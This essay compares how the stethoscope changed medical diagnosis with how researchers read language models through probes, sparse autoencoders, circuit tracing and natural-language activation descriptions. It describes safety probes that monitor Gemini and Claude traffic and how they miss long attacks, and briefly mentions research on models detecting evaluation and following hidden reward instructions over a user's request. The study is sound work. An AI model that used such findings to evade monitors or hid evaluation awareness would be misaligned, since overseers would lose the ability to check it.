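Duffin told 99% Invisible that before the stethoscope, "to be sick, you had to feel sick," and that afterwards "the doctor had to find something." Her claim means two things, and she has better evidence from Laennec's work for one than the other.

The first is that a person can be ill without feeling ill. Laennec thought pectoriloquy could reveal consumption before any other sign did. Duffin remarks in the Éditions BHMS chapter that few doctors had been so definite about an internal organ, least of all in a patient without symptoms. Laennec found exceptions to his rule, but the idea of illness without symptoms did not depend on that one sign.

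The second is that a person who feels ill may not count as ill if the doctor finds nothing. This follows only if doctors assume that every disease has a lesion and that their instruments would detect it. The stethoscope didn't justify either assumption, but some doctors made them anyway, and this still affects patients who have symptoms but normal test results.

In both cases the doctor's finding outweighs the patient's account. Duffin shows that Laennec wanted this, up to a point. Symptoms were "equivocal" because the same one could occur in many illnesses and the doctor had to interpret the patient's description, whereas a sound came directly from the changed organ. In her encyclopedia entry, Duffin calls the result a move from "patient based" to "physician-based" diagnosis. She also reports the criticism that the stethoscope was the first medical technology to reduce the patient's part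 in the illness. Potu is a good counterexample because he noticed the splash in his own chest, but doctors could later predict it in other patients without being told.

Duffin thinks later instruments follow the same pattern. She told Shauna Devine, in *Five Questions with Dr Jacalyn Duffin*, that the stethoscope "heralded" body chemistry and imaging. She told 99% Invisible that X-rays "do the same thing" and that modern scanners look for abnormalities "whether the patient has any symptoms at all or not". This fairly describes how doctors use these instruments, but it does not show that medicine needed the stethoscope first. Doctors who had learned from autopsies to care about lesions would surely have welcomed X-rays anyway.

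### Laennec's own reservations

Laennec, who invented the stethoscope, did not accept the simple version of this argument, in which every disease is a lesion in an organ and the doctor's job is to find it. He warned against it in his 1819 treatise and again in 1826. In the passage, which Éditions BHMS reprints, he calls the anatomical study of disease the only basis of positive knowledge in medicine. But he thought it just as dangerous to focus so exclusively on local lesions that one forgot the lesions could have different causes.

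In his account of the enlarged heart, for example, he wrote that muscles grow with use, as a soldier's arm does, so palpitations that began with nerves or emotion could in time thicken the heart. A pathologist would find the thick muscle but could not see what had upset the patient.

Laennec went further in his lectures at the Collège de France, where he taught from 1822. He divided the body into solids, liquids and a "vital principle", or whatever makes a body alive, and held that a disease could begin in any of them. He called an identifiable change in any of the three a "lesion", so a change in the blood could be a disease even if every organ looked normal. High blood pressure, which doctors now diagnose from a measurement in people who feel well, arguably fits this broad definition better than the narrow one. Laennec still wanted doctors to diagnose by finding the lesion, and he expected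 chemistry, physics and physiology to supply methods for finding changes that dissection could not reveal.

The broad definition brought Laennec into conflict with the organicists, who believed that every disease involved a change in an organ. They suspected him of vitalism, the belief that life depends on something beyond ordinary matter. Duffin questions the label. The table of contents for the French edition of her biography (CHUV's *Sommaire*) lists a section on critics who attacked his lectures for their "supposed vitalism" and another that asks whether he was a vitalist.

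Laennec also told his students that a patient's state of mind affected bodily health. According to *Laennec, René*, this baffled some critics, who thought he was rejecting his own achievement. In the Princeton University Press summary of the biography, the lectures are described as criticizing doctors who took his method too far "at the expense of the patient's story". Laennec wanted the lectures published after his death, but the book never appeared. Duffin told Devine that this was probably because his views seemed backward, and that he had "sound clinical evidence" for them.

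### Angina and spasm

Some of that evidence concerned angina, chest pain that British physicians blamed on hardening of the arteries that supply the heart. Laennec rejected this explanation in an 1809 lecture, seven years before he invented the stethoscope. Autopsies had shown hardened arteries in people who died of other causes, and normal arteries in people he was sure had died of angina. The next year he filed the case of Nicolas Millot, who felt as if someone were tearing off his left breast but whose arteries and valves were normal. Laennec classed angina as a *névrose*, a nervous disease without a lesion, and for a while he believed he had it himself.

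Doctors now attribute most angina to narrowed coronary arteries, so Laennec was wrong about the disease in general. Duffin considers his doubts justified by what he had seen, though she suspects that Millot's pain did not come from the heart. In a 1998 review of the biography, reprinted by AbeBooks, the physician Oglesby Paul found her "unduly defensive" of Laennec at times. Her defence seems reasonable here, because a lesion that is often present without the disease, and sometimes apparently absent with it, is a poor basis for defining the disease. But Laennec had shown only that the evidence did not yet support a lesion, and he concluded that there was none. The stethoscope may have reinforced his mistake, since he took normal heart sounds to mean that the heart had no physical changes, and he probably heard nothing definite in patients with angina.

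Laennec did something similar with heart murmurs, the blowing or rasping noises that sometimes accompany the heartbeat. In 1819 he took some of them as signs of a diseased valve. Then he and his colleagues heard murmurs in anaemic and nervous patients whose hearts looked normal at autopsy, and found that they could produce one by pressing on a healthy artery. He was right to doubt that murmurs were a reliable sign of valve disease, since many are harmless. But by 1823 he was teaching that they indicated spasm, a prolonged contraction of the heart or arteries, which ends at death and leaves nothing for a pathologist to find. Duffin, who is usually sympathetic to him, says that here he "had exceeded the limits of his method".

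In November 1823 a student heard a murmur in a 25-year-old joiner named Jean Juelle and predicted a hardened aortic valve. Laennec listened a week later and had "spasm of the arteries" added to the diagnosis. The autopsy showed that one part of the valve had turned to bone at its base. The student reported this but wrote that it narrowed the artery only a little. Duffin suggests he may have written this out of respect for Laennec. The autopsy supported the student's prediction but could not have ruled out a spasm.

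This is consistent with Duffin's account of what happened to medicine, since doctors could adopt Laennec's instrument and ignore his opinions. But it counts against the idea that the stethoscope forced them to conclude that every disease is a lesion in an organ, because Laennec knew the instrument better than anyone and did not draw that conclusion. He had reason to think that some diseases might leave no mark on an organ, but in angina and murmurs he could not tell a disease without a lesion from one whose lesion he had missed.

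## Historians who put ideas and hospitals before the instrument

Many of Laennec's colleagues may have been close to thinking of every disease as a lesion before they had the stethoscope. Some historians attribute the change in medicine to a new idea of disease, the growth of large hospitals, or patients' loss of power over their doctors, and in their accounts the stethoscope comes late. The order matters for the comparison with AI because AI researchers have instruments but may have no equivalent of a century of autopsies.

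### Foucault and the new way of seeing

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the boldest claim for ideas. In *The Birth of the Clinic* (1973), he argued that medicine changed around 1800, when the Paris anatomist Xavier Bichat began to describe disease as a process that spreads through particular tissues. Each kind of membrane had its own diseases, wherever in the body it lay. A disease now had a location and a course, and doctors could see both most clearly in an opened corpse.

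Symptoms lost much of their value as evidence. In 1810 Laennec's friend Bayle reviewed the usual indications of consumption and rejected them all as uncertain. Doctors who thought this way wanted evidence of the lesion itself, even if they had to produce it by tapping the chest or asking the patient to speak. Foucault writes that to establish such signs was "to draw the dotted outline of the future autopsy". In his account, the stethoscope was another way to establish them.

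He finds the same change in how doctors interpreted the pulse, which they could take without a new instrument. Menuret, an eighteenth-century physician, interpreted a full, strong, rebounding pulse as a sign that the body held too much blood and might bleed violently. Corvisart used the pulse to judge the state of the heart. A strong, hard pulse suggested a heart enlarged by thick muscle, and a soft, slow pulse suggested a heart stretched thin. This is good evidence that an idea can change what doctors look for without new technology.

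By contrast, the microscope was available but not in demand. It was old by 1800, but Bichat refused to use it because "when one looks into darkness everyone sees in his own way". Foucault says the Paris pathologists did without it for several years because they only counted something as a lesion if they could see it with the naked eye.

Foucault is less convincing about modesty. He thinks doctors saw it as an obstacle only once they had a scientific reason to get past it. But he also quotes Zimmermann, a physician he counts among the older kind of clinician. Zimmermann wished doctors were free to lay their hands over the heart to learn the force of the circulation, and complained that morals prevented it, especially with women. A doctor could evidently want to examine the chest without first adopting the new idea of disease.

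### Hospitals and patrons

The medical historian Erwin Ackerknecht gave more weight to institutions. In *Medicine at the Paris Hospital, 1794–1848* (1967), he divided the history of medicine into periods centred on the library (in the Middle Ages), the patient's bedside, the hospital, and finally the laboratory. He dated hospital medicine from 1794, when the revolutionary government founded new medical schools. These schools taught medicine together with surgery, and surgeons were used to asking where in the body the trouble was. The Paris hospitals also took in many patients, about 41,000 in 1817, and doctors routinely opened the bodies of those who died.

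Without such a hospital, Laennec could hardly have found about twenty more cases of pectoriloquy after his first. A doctor who visited paying patients at home might have waited years for a second case, and the family might then have refused a dissection.

The sociologist Nicholas Jewson added an argument about power in his 1976 paper on the disappearance of the "sick-man" from medicine. Nicolson (2009) explains in *Nicholas Jewson and the disappearance of the sick man from medical cosmology* that Jewson saw the wealthy eighteenth-century patient as a patron. These patients could insist that the doctor touch them no more than any other acquaintance would, and they expected explanations they could understand, while poor patients in a hospital had far less say. Doctors also blamed most illness on the body's fluids, which gave them little reason to feel for a damaged organ.

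The York Historian's *Why did Hospital Medicine Emerge in Paris?* (2023) quotes Jewson's list of the innovations of hospital medicine: "structural nosology, localised pathology, physical examination, and statistical analysis". The list has no separate entry for instruments.

Jewson cited no primary sources, so other historians had to check his claims against the records. Nicolson reports that physical examination was rare in the eighteenth century and occurred mostly where patients had less authority or doctors were less attached to the theory of fluids. He concludes that these exceptions strengthen Jewson's case. They do fit it, but exceptions are easier to explain with either of two factors than with only one.

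### Reiser's larger part for instruments

Stanley Joel Reiser, a physician and historian, built *Medicine and the Reign of Technology* (1978) around instruments. Kirkus Reviews described it that year as a chapter-by-chapter account of the pioneers and controversies behind the stethoscope, the blood pressure cuff, X-rays and others. In *Technology and the patient-physician relationship* (2007), Reiser argues that patients forget, exaggerate and feel embarrassed, so once the stethoscope let doctors find signs of disease by themselves, they had less reason to ask about patients' lives.

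Like the historians who put ideas first, Reiser places the idea of the lesion before the stethoscope. He writes in *Technological Medicine* that the wooden tube "changed medicine forever", but he also says that Morgagni's book of 1761 set out the basic way physicians have thought about illness ever since. He counts fifty-five years from that book until the stethoscope gave doctors a general way to apply the idea to living patients.

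Reiser thinks doctors stopped relying on the patient's story mainly because of the stethoscope, while Jewson attributes the change mainly to the hospital. Mary Fissell's study of the Bristol Infirmary in the eighteenth century, which Nicolson summarises, supports Jewson's explanation. As surgeons took over the running of the infirmary from its lay governors, they increasingly treated patients as teaching material, alive and dead. Families sometimes reclaimed a body before the surgeons could dissect it. Most of this happened before the stethoscope existed. The instrument may have mattered more for wealthier patients, whom doctors still saw at home and on more equal terms.

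### Percussion in Vienna

Physicians had a way to examine the living chest fifty-five years before the stethoscope. In 1761, the same year as Morgagni's book, the Viennese physician Leopold Auenbrugger published a short book on percussion. In a translation quoted by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, he offers "a new sign I have discovered for detecting diseases of the chest". The doctor taps the chest slowly and gently with the fingertips, through a shirt or a glove. Auenbrugger injected liquid into the chest of a corpse and found that the area that sounded dull when tapped reached exactly as high as the liquid.

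Percussion was harmless and free, yet in the usual account, doctors ignored it until Corvisart published a French translation with a long commentary in 1808. *Redécouverte de la percussion thoracique et intégration à la méthode anatomoclinique* mentions a translation by Rozière de la Chassagne in 1770, so doctors could have read it in French 38 years earlier.

Foucault thinks the neglect of percussion was natural. Doctors who took a disease to be a set of symptoms had no use for a technique that created a sign where there was no symptom. They needed it only when they began to think of the patient as something like a half-filled barrel. Duffin reasons similarly about the physical signs of heart disease. If Foucault is right, percussion is a clear example of an instrument that arrived before the concept that made it useful.

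The historian Othmar Keel disputes nearly every part of this story. His *L'avènement de la médecine clinique moderne en Europe* (2001) shows that Auenbrugger's teachers in Vienna were already looking for lesions. Anton de Haen, who taught at the university's hospital, tapped patients' bellies to tell trapped gas from fluid. In 1758 he examined a wasted six-year-old with a hugely swollen abdomen, heard a dull drum-like sound and diagnosed gas. The dissection showed a colon stretched into sacs, some full of gas and others of hardened faeces. Three years later Auenbrugger used almost the same Latin word as de Haen for a muffled sound. Keel therefore doubts the popular story that Auenbrugger got the idea of tapping patients from tapping wine casks in his father's inn, or at least doubts that the casks alone were enough to give him the idea.

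Doctors in Vienna also paid attention to the discovery of percussion. The anatomist Lorenz Gasser spent three years checking it on corpses and confirmed it. In 1764 a student, Michael Ganter, applied it to several kinds of heart disease in a thesis that the medical faculty accepted. Maximilian Stoll taught it at the university clinic from 1776 to 1787. The surgeon Joseph von Mohrenheim used it to find pus around the lungs in three patients, and surgery saved one of them, a six-year-old girl.

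Percussion also spread beyond Vienna. In 1908 the historian Bernhard Noltenius found at least fifteen German-language authors who had mentioned it before Corvisart's translation. Alexander Monro *secundus*, a leading professor in Edinburgh, never mentioned it in print, but his students' lecture notes show that he used and taught it from about 1775. Students there could therefore learn percussion from Monro while Cullen was sorting diseases by their symptoms. Keel accepts that the two approaches coexisted, which makes any single date for the change doubtful.

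Fifteen authors in almost fifty years is still not many, but it would be fairer to call Auenbrugger's technique "unevenly used" than "ignored". Keel's evidence that Auenbrugger worked in a school that already had the concept is enough to reject the simplest reading of the case, that the technique came first. This supports the general argument that ideas came before instruments, and it makes the stethoscope look even later, but it counts against Foucault's claim that the idea was missing until Bichat.

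### Other reasons for the delay

If some doctors had the idea by the 1760s, the slow spread of percussion needs another explanation. In a passage of his 1978 book that Keel quotes, Reiser blames Auenbrugger's writing. Auenbrugger's book had only 95 pages, the differences between sounds were slight, and some readers confused percussion with the old practice of shaking the patient. As an example of vague writing, Reiser cites the statement, in English translation, that a sound "duller than natural" means disease. Keel's discussion of the Latin suggests that the translation is partly at fault, since the original word is *altior*, which he takes to mean higher in pitch.

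Corvisart had trouble with the same word, translating it as "more superficial" in one place and taking it to mean "duller" in another. Keel argues that Auenbrugger listened for loudness, pitch and tone quality, whereas Corvisart heard only degrees of dullness, and that Laennec was no better. When colleagues suggested to Laennec that an unusually clear, drum-like sound might reveal air around the lung, he doubted that it ever had. Keel relies partly on later commentators who knew much more about acoustics, so he may credit Auenbrugger with distinctions that Auenbrugger did not quite make. Still, the Paris doctors who made the method famous do seem to have lost part of it.

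Chance also played a part. Stoll died in 1787 at 45. His successor, Jacob Reinlein, was a poor teacher, and the university dismissed him for incompetence in 1795. Percussion seems to have disappeared from the medical clinic under him, though surgeons kept using it. De Haen never mentioned Auenbrugger's discovery in print, possibly out of jealousy. Percussion findings also rarely changed the treatment.

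Some of these obstacles also applied to the stethoscope. Reiser reports that beginners needed several weeks to learn the basics and several months to train the ear, that established doctors disliked becoming students again, and that physicians feared tools would make them look like tradesmen. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why percussion spread so unevenly. Laennec had a much longer book, full of case histories, and a busy hospital where visitors could hear the sounds. He also wrote for doctors whom Corvisart had already taught to tap chests.

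The concept was not sufficient either. Duffin describes two authors who wrote about heart disease as a physical change in the organ but did not use percussion. Allan Burns, whose book came out in Britain in 1809, did not know the technique and was worse than Corvisart at detecting an enlarged heart. Friedrich Kreysig's three volumes on the heart came out in 1814, six years after Corvisart's translation. In them he urged physicians to perform autopsies but ignored percussion.

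### Where the accounts really conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the origin of the idea from its spread. Morgagni, de Haen and Corvisart all looked for lesions without a stethoscope, so the instrument did not create the idea. But only a few teachers in a few cities held it, and it was not yet the ordinary way to make a diagnosis. Large hospitals supplied enough patients and autopsies to work out what the signs meant, and the stethoscope gave doctors many more signs to look for in living patients. Duffin says both that doctors had to think of heart disease as physical before they would look for physical signs of it, and that the stethoscope cleared the way for the new idea of disease. On this reading the two statements are compatible, because Corvisart and Laennec could have had the idea first and then used the instrument to persuade others.

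Historians still disagree about how much the stethoscope added. Paris doctors might have renamed their diseases by 1840 without it, using percussion and more autopsies. Historians could test this with hospital registers and casebooks from places where the stethoscope arrived late. If the new idea was the main cause, diagnoses should have moved from symptoms to lesions before the stethoscope arrived, and about as early for the liver and kidneys as for the lungs. If the hospital mattered most, the change should follow the start of routine autopsies. If the stethoscope had a large effect, chest diagnoses should have changed suddenly soon after it arrived, and diagnoses for other organs should have changed later.

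The doctors who bought a stethoscope early were probably those who already believed in lesions, so a fairer test needs a place that gained or lost a technique by accident, as Vienna did when Stoll died. If case notes from both of its clinics survive, they might show whether the physicians under Reinlein went back to diagnosing by symptoms while the surgeons, who still tapped chests, did not.

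## How researchers read a neural network while it runs

A doctor can listen to a patient's chest without changing the heart or lungs. Researchers can likewise read a neural network without changing it, by copying its activations as the computer calculates them. They can also change an activation partway through a run and see what happens to the output, which Laennec could not do with a stethoscope. Such easy access may weaken the comparison with bodies, but it is useful. Reading can show that some information is present at a given point in the network, but to learn whether the output depends on that information, researchers usually have to change something.

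Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. These vectors are often thousands of numbers long, and most of the tools for reading the network start from one.

### Probes

A probe reads one property from an activation vector, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. It multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a learned number in another vector, *w*, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset *b*. It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

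*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For example, if *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82. The probe measures how far *h* lies along the direction *w*. Because the probe only reads *h*, the network runs exactly as it would without the probe.

Researchers train a probe on examples with known answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind did this. Security experts collected and labelled short requests for help with attacks. They also labelled harmless questions that look similar, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. More harmless examples came from ordinary chat and coding requests, with personal details removed. A program ran the model on each text, saved the activations from a middle layer,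 and adjusted *w* and *b* until the scores were close to 1 for attacks and 0 for everything else. Without the similar-looking harmless questions, the probe might have learned only to recognise the topic of computer security.

A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance that the request is an attack only if about 82% of requests with that score are attacks, which depends on how common attacks are. A probe trained on a set where half the examples are attacks will give scores that are far too high for ordinary traffic. Like a blood-sugar reading, the score means little until someone picks a cut-off and tests it on new cases.

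A probe's accuracy can mislead too. If a small model gets 90% of hard questions wrong, a rule that always predicts "wrong" is 90% accurate without using the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a rule that always guesses the more common answer and with predictions from simple features of the prompt. One probe seemed to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions about the period before its training cut-off. Most of its advantage disappeared when the probe was compared with the predictions from prompt features, so it may have detected little more than the type of question.

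### Probes on models in public use

A probe scores every token, and the simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. This works for short requests, but a few harmful lines barely change the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues got better results with a probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to judge the same requests.

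| Type of error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

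Another design, which relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens, caught every attack in very long requests but also flagged 82% of the harmless long ones.

To compare the methods, Kramár and colleagues combined the errors from all their test sets, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The chosen probe had a combined error of 2.64%, somewhat worse than the 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the model being monitored has already computed the activations. When the team passed the 8% of requests for which the probe's results were least certain to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The company has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

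These error rates come from test sets, and real traffic contains far fewer attacks. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, based on its rates for short requests. Fewer than one alarm in seventy would indicate a real attack, which is a good reason to have something slower and more accurate check them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this arrangement to watch for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that scores each conversation as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and that model at 45%. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000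 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a new system runs alongside the existing one. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design, in which a language model checked every exchange.

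The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged. The error rate is unknown because nobody reports how many of those queries were harmless. But false alarms can't outnumber flags, so if nearly all queries were harmless, the specificity was at least about 99.95%. The traffic figures don't give the sensitivity, because no one knows how many harmful queries went unflagged. Laennec's published cases have a similar gap.

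### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns a large set of features and describes each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few of them. It does this in two steps:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*₂

The encoding step resembles thousands of probes working side by side. Each row of the table of numbers *E* is a direction, and each entry in *f* is the strength of one feature. The function σ sets weak strengths to zero. In the decoding step, each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the autoencoder adds these up in proportion to their strengths to get *x̂*, its reconstruction of *x*. Training tries to make this quantity small:

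‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The other penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). It could reconstruct the activation as three units of (1, 0) plus four of (0, 1), or as five units of (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty favours the second because it uses one direction instead of two. Researchers hope that the network builds its activations from a few meaningful directions, and that the description with the fewest directions will use those same ones.

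Early sparse autoencoders penalised the sum of the features' strengths instead of the number of active features. This also keeps most features at zero, but it weakens the features that remain active. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer a version that learns a threshold for each feature, because this separates whether a feature is active from how strong it is. They published autoencoders with between about 16,000 and a million features for Google's open Gemma 3 models, and aimed for between 10 and 150 features to be active at a time. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools, so publishing them did not mean it expected to rely on them.

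Reading the features does not affect the network, but putting the reconstructed activations back into it, a common check, does. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. More features did not always help. For the parts of the network that move information between tokens, a set of 65,000 features gave less stable results than one of 16,000. The team suspects that the larger set had split broad, steady features into less consistent fragments.

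### How a feature gets its name

A new feature is identified only by its position in the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents an early way to describe what it responds to. Researchers search 50,000 fragments of text for the 20 that activate the feature most strongly. They show five of these to a language model, GPT-4, with the feature's strength at each token, and ask it for a description. Another model, GPT-3.5, uses only the description to predict the feature's strength on ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

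Naming features is cheap enough to do in bulk. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports naming 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring the names.

A feature's name can be misleading even if it scores well. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions. For example, a feature for animals might be inactive whenever the text mentions a snake, because a separate snake feature is active instead. Anyone who relied on the name would conclude that the text contained no animal. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a name such as "legal language" might correctly describe dozens of features and so fail to distinguish them. It also cites a finding that features from untrained networks with random weights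 get similar scores to features from trained ones. A good score therefore shows that the name predicts when the feature is active, but not that the feature matters to the network.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models from different companies each name features and test the other's names. The test is harder because some passages activate a similar feature but not the named one, so a vague name should fail. Laennec needed a test like this for pectoriloquy, one that included patients whose voices came through the chest wall for some reason other than a cavity.

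### Tracing a calculation through a substitute network

A list of active features does not explain how the network got from one to the next. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of units that transforms the information at each token. The team trained a set of sparse features to imitate the blocks, then built a replacement network that used these features instead of the blocks and kept the original attention.

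For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement network chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The team had excluded prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the replacement got wrong at each step and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output matches the original's exactly.

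With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple multiplication:

effect = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a feature has strength 4 and its connection to a later feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the later feature's input. The team draws all these effects as a graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, and then removes the unimportant parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other points in the graph, usually hundreds, while losing only about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

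One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, which started at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", went through features for using each word's first letter, and met at features that promote the output "DAG". The word "National" had little effect in the graph. The team suspects that it influenced the model's attention patterns, which the method cannot explain.

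The corrections guarantee that the output matches the original network's, so the match is no evidence that the network works the way the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features' directions in the original network, and later features and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted. This test changes the original run, whereas the tracing only reads it.

Anthropic released the code for other researchers in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The interpretability company Goodfire replicated the method on a simple mechanism and found interesting structure, but also hints that different substitute networks might break the same calculation into different steps.

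### Putting activations into words

An expert still has to interpret the features and graphs, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers have therefore also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) builds on earlier work with models that answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers train the copy on about a million examples, in which they insert an activation vector where a word would normally go and ask a question about it. Training took 10 hours of computing on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"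 The researchers also ask it with the options reversed, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

Oracles are poor at indicating when they can't answer a question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also fail to report information that is in the activations, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between the information present and the information the oracle can put into words.

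The question itself can give the oracle a hint, much as a student who knows what the professor expects may hear it in the patient's chest. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no specific question. They train two language models together. One gets an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The other gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

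error = ‖*h* − rebuilt(*z*)‖²

If the English description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. The team measures how much of the variation between the original activations is preserved in the rebuilt ones, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after both models had been trained on summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

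The two models might have developed a private code that only looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from these altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But a description can help rebuild an activation and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares vectors without checking whether the description's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements, such as a description of a text about Korean history that named a historical source the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.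 The team treats the descriptions as suggestions to test by other means.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned Russian well before it wrote any, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

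Accurate rebuilding does not guarantee useful descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions of activations from the small model Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to work out a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, from either the text or descriptions of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for nearly every wording of the question, so the activations held information that the model could not or would not report when asked directly. All the test scores rose early in training, but some later fell even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

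Both kinds of text-producing tool read the network without changing it, but they take far more computation than a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A company could use the tool to investigate a puzzling conversation, but not to monitor all its traffic.

### Changing the run

If a researcher subtracts (1, 0) from the activation (2, 1) in the probe example, the activation becomes (1, 1) and the probe's score falls from 0.82 to 0.50. The model's behavior may not change, because the later layers may not use the direction that the probe measures. To find out, the researcher has to let the run continue.

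Researchers can remove a unit or a feature by setting it to zero, which they call ablation. If the output gets much worse, the network was probably using it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this damage to rank features by importance. But the later layers may rarely receive a zero there, in which case part of the damage comes from the unusual input and not from the missing information.

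In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, they might run the model on "The capital of France is" and then on "The capital of Italy is", and copy one activation from the Italian run into the French one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried the information that made the difference. The researcher can repeat this at each layer and token to find where the information is. The drawback is that someone has to write a suitable pair of prompts.

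Steering means adding a direction to an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rule

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where Δ is the direction and α sets how strong the push is relative to the activation's own size. They tried it on a rhyming couplet whose opening line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the next one, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version of the description. The difference between the two was Δ. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

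The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation instead had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. A failed intervention is weak evidence against a reading, since the model may store its plan in another layer or spread it over several tokens.

The mouse result could also mean only that the push made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment mostly rules this out. A user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they pushed in a random direction, although the edit had not asked for odd numbers. However, the original behaviour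 depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

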